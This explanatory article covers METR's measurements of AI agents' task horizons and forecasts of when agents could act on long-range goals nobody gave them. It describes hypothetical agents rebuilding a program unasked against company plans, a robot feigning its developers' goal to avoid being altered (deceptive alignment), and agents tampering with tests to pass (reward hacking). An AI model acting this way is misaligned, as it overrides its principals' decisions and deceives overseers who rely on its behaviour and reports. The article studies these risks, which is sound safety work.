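# Forecasting when growing agent task horizons make long-range AI goals actionable

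## What makes a long-range goal actionable for an AI agent?

An AI agent is a computer program in which a model, usually a large language model, chooses one action after another to reach a result. The model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called a scaffold, gives it tools such as a web browser or a command line, stores its notes and calls it again after every step. Early agents could finish only tasks that take a skilled person seconds or minutes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that the length of task the best models can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

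Businesses can use the growth in agents' task horizons as a rough guide to which jobs they can soon hand over. The growth also matters for AI safety. An AI system might come out of training with a goal that nobody gave it, possibly about events weeks or months ahead. If reaching that goal takes more work than the system can manage, the goal has no visible effect. A system that can complete longer tasks might begin to act on the same goal.

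### An outcome a month away

A hypothetical company uses an agent for miscellaneous software tasks and plans to retire an old billing program at the end of the month. By some accident of training, the agent prefers that the old program stay in service. "Prefers" here means only that the agent leans towards whichever option makes that outcome likelier. The company will keep the old program only if somebody rebuilds it to do everything the planned replacement does. Nobody has asked the agent to do this work, which would take a skilled engineer 40 hours.

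An employee now opens a ten-minute session and asks the agent to correct a misprint on an invoice. Nothing the agent can do in ten minutes alters the old billing program's chances, so it corrects the misprint, exactly as an agent indifferent to billing programs would. Someone who observed a thousand such sessions could not tell the two agents apart. Training on these sessions would not select against the preference either, because both agents would earn the same score. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a simpler example. If pressing a button is the only way to light a lamp, a system that maximises button presses and a system that maximises lamplight behave identically.

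Some forty-hour jobs could be done in 240 separate ten-minute sessions, but METR does not count such work as long. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running record of its measurements, METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. The rebuilding is work of this kind, so an agent that started afresh every ten minutes would spend each session relearning what earlier sessions had found.

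### Four lengths of time

Discussions of long-running agents tend to run together four lengths that the example keeps apart.

The task horizon (or time horizon) measures how difficult a task an agent can complete at a stated success rate, with difficulty expressed as the time a skilled human needs. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would succeed at about half of the tasks as long as the rebuilding. METR rejects the common reading of the figure as the time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions and often write in one go what a programmer would write in several attempts.

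Run length is the time an agent works, or the number of steps it takes, before it stops or a person steps in. At five times human speed, the 40-hour rebuilding would need an eight-hour run. An agent that watches the billing server for a month and restarts it after each crash has a far longer run, though no single thing it does would take a person more than a few minutes. Terminology varies between papers. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, uses "horizon" for the number of decisions a task requires. It distinguishes this from context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once, because a scaffold can get a model through a long task with a short context by summarising as it goes.

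An episode is the stretch of activity over which training scores a model's behaviour. Developers often pick a natural unit, such as one game of chess or one conversation, and give the reward at its end. In his report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith warns that the unit developers call an episode may differ from the period whose consequences actually influence training. He recounts an experiment in which Krueger and colleagues (2020) let simple agents choose each day between 1 point for themselves and 10 points for the next day's agent. If each day is an episode, one would expect the agents to take the 1 point, and they learned to do so under policy gradients, a common training method. But some agents trained with Q-learning, another method, learned to choose the 10 points for the next day's agent almost 90% of the time. Developers who want to know how far ahead consequences influence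 their training therefore have to examine the method in detail, and preferably run the experiment.

Finally, the goal horizon is how far in the future the outcomes are that a system acts to bring about. For the agent with the billing program, it is a month. A goal horizon can extend past the episode, which is the stretch of time that training rewards. In Carlsmith's example, developers train a model to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes, but it could learn to maximise gold coins over all time. This would be a beyond-episode goal because it includes outcomes after the ten minutes end.

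Small changes to the billing example pull these lengths apart.

| Case | Human time for the task | Run length | Episode in training | Goal horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent rebuilds the old program unasked | 40 hours | 8 hours | 10 minutes | 1 month |
| One changed line in a settings file would save the program | 1 minute | seconds | 10 minutes | 1 month |
| The agent watches the server and restarts it after crashes | a few minutes | 1 month | 10 minutes | a few minutes |
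| The company orders the rebuilding for tomorrow, from an agent with training on whole projects | 40 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours | 1 day |

If changing one line in the settings file would save the old program, the agent could act on its month-long preference in the middle of the misprint job, and a careful employee might notice. Short sessions therefore hide a long-range goal only when every effective step towards it is long. The order for tomorrow shows that an agent can also be very good at long tasks and have no goals about anything beyond the delivery date.

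### Competence, opportunity and persistence

A goal is actionable for an agent when the agent could carry out a plan to achieve it. For the billing program, this requires competence, opportunity and persistence at the same time.

Competence is the ability to do the 40 hours of work if someone set the agent to it. The measured trends cover this ability, within limits. METR draws its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and makes them self-contained, with results that a computer can check. It widened the range in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the gains remained exponential for some capabilities, but models were weaker where the work called for judgement. For example, METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful. The horizon figure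 is therefore a much better guide to whether an agent could rebuild a billing program than to whether it could persuade the company's managers to keep the program.

Opportunity means access, time and freedom from interruption. The agent needs permission to change the billing code, computing time for an eight-hour run, and no one to stop it halfway. Evaluators supply all of this in a test, along with the instructions, so a horizon figure doesn't show whether a deployed agent would have it. Opportunity also includes other people's help. One of the researchers behind the measurements points out in a note for METR (2026) that most month-long human work requires collaboration, while METR's tasks involve no back-and-forth with a person. An employee on a month-long project gets corrections from a manager, but an agent pursuing a goal nobody assigned would have to do without them or ask for them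 under some pretext.

Opportunity depends on the company's decisions, which probably depend on the agent's competence. A firm whose agent can finish week-long projects has a strong reason to assign it such projects and give it the access they require.

Persistence means that the agent keeps to its goal and plan until the work is finished. The closest term in the survey by Chen and colleagues is coherence, which means that the agent's actions stay consistent with one evolving picture of the goal and how to reach it. Agents that lack it forget earlier decisions, declare half-finished jobs done or drift away from the goal. Horizon measurements capture some of this, because an agent can't complete many hours' worth of debugging without sticking to a plan. But an agent in a test has its instructions in front of it and nothing else to do, while the agent with the billing program would have to pursue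 its project across many sessions and alongside tasks for other people.

An agent could keep its goal between sessions but lose track of its plan. If the goal is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, it is present every time someone starts the agent. But the agent will know that half the billing code is finished only if it can save notes and find them again. Chen and colleagues treat such long-term memory as a property of the whole system, independent of how much text the model can read at once.

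A forecast of when the 50% horizon will reach 40 hours is a forecast about competence. It gives some information about persistence but none about opportunity. Agents with shorter horizons will occasionally complete 40-hour tasks, so the forecast date is not a strict lower limit on when an agent could first complete one.

### Where the idea comes from

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described how a system might behave well only because it is not yet capable enough to do otherwise. Developers choose the objective used to score a model in training, but training selects models by their output, not by the objective, if any, that they pursue internally. A model can therefore score well while pursuing a different objective from the one its developers chose, which Hubinger and colleagues call pseudo-alignment. In one form, suboptimality alignment, a model with the wrong objective behaves as its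 developers wish because of some defect in how it pursues that objective, such as limited computation, missing information or bad reasoning.

Their first example is a cleaning robot whose objective is to minimise the amount of stuff in existence. It mistakenly believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed, so it cleans diligently until it learns otherwise. In their second example, which is closer to the billing program, a system can pursue its objective through a simple strategy that its developers would welcome or a complicated one that they would not. At first it is aware only of the simple strategy, and it behaves well until it has run long enough to come up with the complicated one.

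The billing agent behaves outwardly like the system in the 2019 example, but the reason may differ. That system has not yet thought of the complicated strategy, whereas the billing agent may know that a rebuild would save the program but be unable to finish one.

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish this condition from deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well so that training will not change its objective. They illustrate deception with a robot on a small grid. Its developers want it to go to corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible in five rounds. If it goes to B in either of the first two rounds, the developers alter it so that it goes to A in every later round. Going to B immediately therefore yields one visit, while going to A twice and then to B yields three, so a robot that knows the rules will pretend to share the developers' goal. The billing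 agent in its ten-minute session is not pretending. It does not need to know how its training works, and an investigator who searched its reasoning for deceit would find none, because correcting the misprint is the best thing it can do.

This argument rests on thought experiments, and the 2019 paper reports no trained system that behaves this way. The argument also concerns models that search internally for actions that score well on their own objective, and Hubinger and colleagues concede that such search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent goal.

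They also left open how capable an agent must be. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a scale that can help. It treats artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human abilities across the board, as a matter of degree rather than a single threshold. He calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. A one-second AGI can answer trivia questions and recognise objects. A one-hour AGI can sit exams and do most tasks in office jobs, and a one-day AGI can negotiate business deals or develop new apps. A one-month AGI can, among other things, coherently carry out medium-term plans such as founding a startup.

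Ngo thought the hard part was staying coherent over time. He argued that humans struggle with this too, and that longer episodes take a model further from what it was trained on. Training on long tasks also takes more computing power and calendar time. He expected that at the end of 2025, the best humans would still be better than AI at robustly pursuing a plan over several days. His prediction is consistent with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of late 2025, had a 50% horizon of a little under five hours, with a wide margin of error.

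Ngo's scale is more demanding than METR's, which is based on a 50% success rate on a particular set of tasks, mostly in software. Ho (2025) raised this difference in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, asking why people still wrote their own emails if AI systems could really do most hour-long tasks. A commenter on Ngo's post doubted that AI systems could be graded by how long tasks take people. He wrote that summarising a 10,000-page book and inventing a new kind of lidar (a laser distance sensor) might each take a person a month, but he expected language models to manage the summary soon and the invention never. Ngo conceded that AI systems would not become able to do all month-long tasks at the same time, but predicted that they would do so closer together than one would otherwise expect. For the billing agent, the kind of work therefore matters as well as its 40-hour length.

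In an early forecast from the same discussion, Ngo guessed, haphazardly by his own account, that t would grow tenfold every year and a half. At that rate, agents would stay coherent over several days six or seven years later, in about 2029 or 2030. Another commenter expected slow growth followed by rapid growth, because systems that had mastered half-hour tasks would soon generalise to longer ones and would speed up AI research itself. They disagreed about when agents will be able to complete work like the 40-hour rebuilding. It is a separate question whether the change would be gradual enough for the company to find abandoned attempts on the billing code first, or so sudden that it would notice nothing until the rebuilt program was running.

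## How is the task horizon measured, and where does it stand?

Most forecasts of when an agent could do a task like the 40-hour rebuilding start from METR's measurements. A task horizon is an estimate that combines human completion times, test runs of AI agents and a fitted curve. Each has its own errors, which are largest for long tasks.

### Timing people

METR combined three sets of tasks to put very different models on one scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no single test suited both GPT-2, from 2019, which could barely produce a coherent paragraph, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025, which could write complex programs. One set has 66 single-step tasks from software work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds. Another, HCAST, covers machine learning, cybersecurity, software engineering and general reasoning. METR used 97 of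 its 189 tasks in 2025, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The hardest set, RE-Bench, has research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. The combined suite had 170 tasks.

METR measures how long the tasks take by hiring professionals in the relevant field, with about five years' experience on average, and asking them to finish as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that there are typically about four attempts per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives a single very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. For example, attempts of one hour and four hours give a human time of two hours. METR used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks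 in the 2026 suite that had no usable timings, often because too few people succeeded.

These times may be too long or too short, depending on what one wants to know. METR thinks they are probably longer than a professional would need for similar work in their own job, because the people it hires start each task with little context. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. The billing program would therefore count as a 40-hour task if an engineer new to the company needed 40 hours to rebuild it, even if its maintainer could do it in ten.

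Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect. If two of four people give up on a task, its human time comes only from the two who found it manageable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, found that counting failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28–47%. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, also objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people.

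### Running the agents

METR then tests each model on the same tasks. It chooses a scaffold, fixes spurious failures on a small set of practice tasks, and runs the agent six independent times on each task in the main set. The original study used around eight runs per task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Each run has a limit on time and on tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) counts 24,008 distinct runs in the public data for the current suite.

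An automatic scorer decides whether a run succeeded. Agents sometimes satisfy the scorer without doing the task (reward hacking), for instance by tampering with the tests. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then decide whether to change the score. The whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks per model, and METR skips some models. In September 2026 its public record still had no horizon for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3.

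### The curve and its slope

The method depends on how well the time people need for a task predicts whether an agent will succeed at it. METR reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that it was a strong predictor, and attributed this to agents having more trouble stringing many actions together than carrying out any single step.

For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls in an S-shape from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. If *p* is the probability of success on a task with human time *t*, the formula is:

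log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. If *t* is in minutes, α is the log-odds for a one-minute task. The slope β is how much the log-odds fall each time the human time doubles.

At a 50% success rate, the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80%, the odds are 4 to 1 and their natural logarithm is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β). The ratio between the two horizons therefore depends only on the slope, β.

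Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of ten hours and a slope of 0.6. It would succeed on about 35% of 20-hour tasks and 23% of 40-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be two hours. With a slope of 0.4 and the same 50% horizon, it would succeed on 31% of 40-hour tasks, but its 80% horizon would be only 54 minutes. With a flatter curve, task length predicts success less well, so the model fails on more short tasks and succeeds on more long ones.

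The logistic shape is mainly a convenience. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to mathematical programming problems and compares the logistic curve with one on which success decays exponentially with the time humans need. Both curves rank the models similarly and give horizons of roughly the same size, so a logistic fit is weak evidence about how agents fail. The horizons are also specific to the problems and people used to measure them.

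According to METR, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours solves some two-hour tasks every time, fails others every time and has mixed results on the rest. For example, GPT-5, whose horizon METR had put at 2 hours 17 minutes, had each of these outcomes on about a third of the tasks that take 90 minutes to three hours.

Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern in the whole dataset. When one model attempts the same task several times, all attempts have the same result in 83% of cases. If each attempt were an independent draw with the probability given by the curve, this would happen in about 60% of cases. Repeating a task therefore adds much less information than trying a new one, and a precise estimate of the horizon requires many different tasks.

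Similar tasks add less information than unrelated ones, so METR groups tasks into families and weights each task by the inverse square root of its family's size. A family of nine tasks therefore counts as much as three unrelated tasks. To estimate the horizon's margin of error, METR repeatedly resamples families, tasks and runs at random, refits the curve each time and measures how much the horizon varies.

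### From Time Horizon 1.0 to 1.1

In January 2026, METR replaced its original task suite, Time Horizon 1.0, with Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total to 228. Most of the removals and revisions dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scorers or tasks that were easy to cheat on. METR also re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models. The table gives some of its 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

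| Model | Release | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

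The new estimates generally fall within the old intervals. But estimates fell for older models and rose for recent ones, so growth looks faster on the new suite. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models released since 2024. The doubling time since 2019 remained at 196 days, partly because METR kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

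Some of the change in recent growth probably comes from changes to the task suite. METR had no rigid rule for choosing tasks, and it believes the added tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the original ones. The intervals for the doubling time since 2023 also overlap considerably, at 129–211 days for the old suite and 107–161 days for the new one.

At the same time, METR switched the software that runs the tests from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. When it ran the original tasks on both systems, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. Random variation between runs could explain part of this. METR attributes most of the differences between the two versions to the new tasks and to noise, and a relatively small share to the software.

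### Why the top of the scale is hard to read

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR estimated its 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). David Rein of METR told readers, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the suite, so METR had little evidence of where its ability ended. Its estimated horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but Lee points out that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

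The difficult tasks also have the least reliable human completion times. Time Horizon 1.1 included 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them, compared with six of 14 in the original suite. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* restricts its analysis of HCAST and RE-Bench to 96 tasks with human timings, which leaves out most of the long ones.

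When few tasks are near the horizon, the estimate depends heavily on the slope. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks and METR has little evidence about longer ones. Its 50% horizon would be about ten hours with a slope of 0.6 and about 22 hours with a slope of 0.4.

This may explain why a small fitting error could matter so much. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted coefficients from becoming too large. The penalty flattens the curve, which tends to lengthen a strong model's 50% horizon. The first published estimates for Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%, which imply a slope of only 0.37. By April the 50% estimate had fallen to 12 hours, as one would expect if the penalty had been too strong.

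Reward hacking can also inflate the measured horizon. Imagine that a model appears to succeed on 60% of eight-hour tasks, but reviewers find that it cheated in one in six of those successes. Its real success rate is 50%, so its 50% horizon is eight hours. If the reviewers had missed the cheating, a curve with a slope of 0.6 would have put the horizon at almost 13 hours. Decisions about what counts as cheating can therefore change the result substantially, especially when only a few tasks determine the upper end of the curve.

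METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time horizon measurements in May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite. The 80% horizon is easier to measure for such a model because it falls among shorter tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts it at four hours for Mythos Preview.

### Are all doublings equally hard?

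On METR's chart, an increase from 3 minutes to 30 looks the same as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both are tenfold. The logistic formula also treats them the same way, because it assumes every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at UC Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models.

They use item-response theory, which educational testers use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. In their main version, each task has its own difficulty, which they infer from how the models perform on it. They then relate this difficulty to how long the task takes humans, using a spline, a flexible curve that can rise or stay level as human time increases but can't fall, and doesn't have to be straight.

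The curve relating task length to difficulty for AI systems was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Within the flat range, longer tasks are barely harder than shorter ones, so raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. By Lee's figures, GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes and o1, from December 2024, had a horizon of 40 minutes. Most of that tenfold increase lies in the flat range, so it required less improvement than another tenfold increase, to almost seven hours, would.

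To check that the curve was not just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly set aside a fifth of the task families and predicted their results from the rest. Their estimates were more accurate than the straight-line version's on all 12 measures they used. Much of the gain came from models with horizons of 2–15 minutes, and the new estimates for some of these fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. The analysis therefore changes the estimates for earlier models more than those for current ones.

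Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their direct estimates of each model's ability, once rescaled, were almost identical to METR's horizons, so METR's chart may be a good record of ability even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading.

Its meaning for longer tasks is less certain. The suite's tasks go up to about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising in a straight line beyond that. If difficulty flattened again around 40 hours, a small improvement in ability could bring the rebuilding and much longer projects within reach at almost the same time. If difficulty rose steeply there, horizons would grow slowly even with models improving as fast as before.

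### Errors in the human times

METR's calculations treat the time a human needs for each task as exact, although it may come from a handful of attempts or from an expert's guess. ErnestScribbler reran the analysis with this uncertainty included, using almost entirely AI-written code, and the intervals for the horizons became 14% wider. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

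The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense, because an error that makes every task look twice as long also doubles every model's horizon and leaves the rate of growth unchanged. ErnestScribbler thinks an error that grows with task length could change the doubling time. For example, METR might have had its strongest people attempt the hardest tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

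### The November 2026 update

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, the update includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as tasks that are more open-ended.

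*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information as reporting that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and rounded, so they deserve less confidence than the values METR published in January.

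They are at least consistent with the earlier measurements. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with a horizon of 214 minutes on Time Horizon 1.1, and GPT-6 Astra followed about 13 months later. If Astra's 50% horizon is 40 hours, the horizon doubled about three and a half times between them, or once every 3.7 months. This check is rough because it uses only two models and the suite changed in between.

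The reported doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, also falls between METR's January figures of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Some outlets, including Newsroom America, say the original chart showed a doubling every four months. METR's headline figure in March 2025 was seven months for the whole period since 2019, and the shorter figures describe more recent models.

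Benjamin Todd, founder of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reached a similar result using Anthropic's internal index of model capabilities. Naam reports that Todd estimated the best available models can complete tasks of 30–40 hours. But converting the index into hours requires an already established relationship between the index and measured horizons. If Todd took this relationship from METR's data, his estimate would share many of the errors in that data.

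A work week is 40 hours, the same length as the rebuilding. If the human times in the new suite are off by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered, a reported horizon of 40 hours could mean a true horizon anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of that size would make the date at which agents reach a given horizon a little over four months earlier or later.

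## When would week-long and month-long tasks come within reach if the trend holds?

If the doubling time stays constant, anyone can work out when agents will reach a given horizon. The waiting time depends on how many doublings lie between the present horizon and the target:

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(target length ÷ present horizon)

Suppose agents have a horizon of 10 hours and it doubles every four months. They would reach a 40-hour task, a week of human work, after two doublings, or eight months. A month of human work, 167 hours, would take about two more doublings, or another eight months.

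### Dates for a week and a month

The table below takes Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026, as the formula's starting point, because the report that GPT-6 Astra can finish about a work week of human work is second-hand and rounded. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, give METR's estimates for the leading April model as 17.4 hours at 50% success and 3.1 hours at 80%. The table uses 16 hours at 50% because METR considers measurements above that unreliable.

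The shortest doubling time in the table, 3.6 months, is the recent figure from Faisal's article. Four months is close to what Malo and colleagues found for models released since 2023, and seven months is METR's original figure for 2019 to 2025. Each entry gives the wait in months from April 2026 and the resulting date.

| Doubling time | 40 hours at 50% | 167 hours at 50% | 40 hours at 80% | 167 hours at 80% |
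|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 5 (September 2026) | 12 (April 2027) | 13 (May 2027) | 21 (January 2028) |
| 4 months | 5 (September 2026) | 14 (June 2027) | 15 (July 2027) | 23 (March 2028) |
| 7 months | 9 (January 2027) | 24 (April 2028) | 26 (June 2028) | 40 (August 2029) |

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so the first entry fits the report of a work week. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 3.6-month doubling time probably takes Astra into account. If Astra's 50% horizon is 40 hours, the 50% horizon would reach a month of work in April 2027 if it doubles every 3.6 months, or in November 2027 if it doubles every seven months.

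If the true 50% horizon in April was 8 hours instead of 16, the 50% dates are too early by one doubling, which is 3.6 months in the first row and seven months in the last. A mistake in the doubling time matters more for distant targets. The fastest and slowest rows differ by less than five months for week-long tasks at 50%, but by more than a year and a half for month-long tasks at 80%.

Starting from Naam's four hours instead of 3.1 would bring the 80% dates forward by one to three months. METR has found very similar trends at 50% and 80%, so the table assumes the same doubling time for both. Going from 50% to 80% success on week-long tasks would then take another 2.4 doublings, or eight or nine months at the fastest rate and well over a year at the slowest.

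Some week-long tasks were probably within reach before any of these dates. The April model's horizons were 16 hours at 50% success and 3.1 hours at 80%. On the curve through those two points, it would succeed at 32% of 40-hour tasks and 12% of 167-hour tasks, although METR's suite at the time had no tasks that long.

### Published forecasts

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind METR's first horizon chart, put the 50% horizon of leading models such as o3 at around 110 minutes. METR extrapolated from the trend that month-long tasks would come within reach between 2027 and 2031, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short summary of the paper.

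The formula gives dates in the same range. Going from 110 minutes to 167 hours takes 6.5 doublings. Counting from o3's release in April 2025, the horizon would reach 167 hours in early 2029 if it doubles every seven months, or in mid-2027 if it doubles every four.

Malo and colleagues used METR's later data to study whether companies might build software they now buy. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of leading models' horizons against release date, leaving out models with a 50% horizon above 16 hours. They estimate that the 50% horizon has doubled every 129 days since 2023, with a 95% interval of 102 to 154 days, which is about a sevenfold increase each year.

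Malo and colleagues then extended the line to a workday, a workweek, a workmonth and a workyear of 2,000 hours. To see how much the dates depended on individual models, they resampled the models 10,000 times and reported the middle 90% of the resulting dates. They call the dates an extrapolation that holds if the trend continues. The ranges don't account for the chance that it won't, or for errors in METR's tasks or human times.

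The table above starts from a single model, which may lie above or below the trend. A line through many models reduces that error, and its doubling time is similar to the table's. If the horizon starts at the table's value and doubles every 129 days, it reaches a month of work at 50% success in June 2027. The ends of the interval give March and September 2027.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario AI 2027, forecasts a different kind of event. In that scenario, AI systems take over AI research and quickly become far more capable than people. The group's November 2026 update, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes on his blog, thezvi, covers a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could take over AI research, and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work. All the group's forecasters expect the first to arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development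 by much. They give the second a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

These forecasts changed quickly. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, moved his median for the Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027 after the update. Mowshowitz agrees that the forecast should move earlier but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%.

A system that could take over AI research could presumably complete many month-long software tasks, so the group's forecast fits the faster rows of the table. But an agent that can complete half of METR's month-long tasks would not necessarily be able to take over AI research, because it could still be poor at choosing which research to do.

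### Could AI research speed up the trend?

The group's biggest reason for changing its forecasts was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If AI systems help build their successors, each generation could arrive sooner than a constant doubling time implies. METR investigated whether this was already happening at Anthropic.

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave them data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let them interview staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they thought the true figure could be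 anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

METR estimated that progress on Anthropic's index of benchmark results was 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This was higher than Anthropic's earlier published estimate of 1.7 because METR included new models that Anthropic had not yet released.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this estimate was very uncertain. Anthropic's researchers said they used AI mainly as an assistant, and that fully autonomous contributions played a smaller part. In informal polls, some employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave these estimates very little weight, because respondents put little effort into them and speeding up individuals does not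 speed up the whole company by the same amount.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and describe the important ones in general terms. It added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

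Critics also told Mother Jones that METR is a weak check on Anthropic because it depends on the company's cooperation for access. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

Anthropic's pace may also differ from that of the frontier as a whole. If the whole frontier had started to move 1.9 times as fast, the doubling time for horizons should have fallen by almost half. There is no such drop among public models, since the reported doubling time of 3.6 months is within the range METR had already found in January. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up with the leaders.

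The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, suggests a similar pace. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. Naam's rule of thumb is that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Under that rule, the two rates imply doubling times of 3.7 and 4.3 months, close to those in the top two rows of the table.

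Even a modest acceleration would bring the later dates noticeably closer. Suppose the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. Month-long tasks would then come within reach at a 50% success rate after 11 months instead of 12, and at 80% after 16 instead of 21. If the pattern never stopped, the horizon would grow without limit within 36 months, because the doubling times add up to a finite total. No real process can grow without limit, so forecasters who use this curve have to say where it would end.

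Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on more than the skill of the AI systems. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three steps. More capable models supply more research labour. This labour adds to the total research effort, which also includes experiments that need computing power. That effort then produces more capable models.

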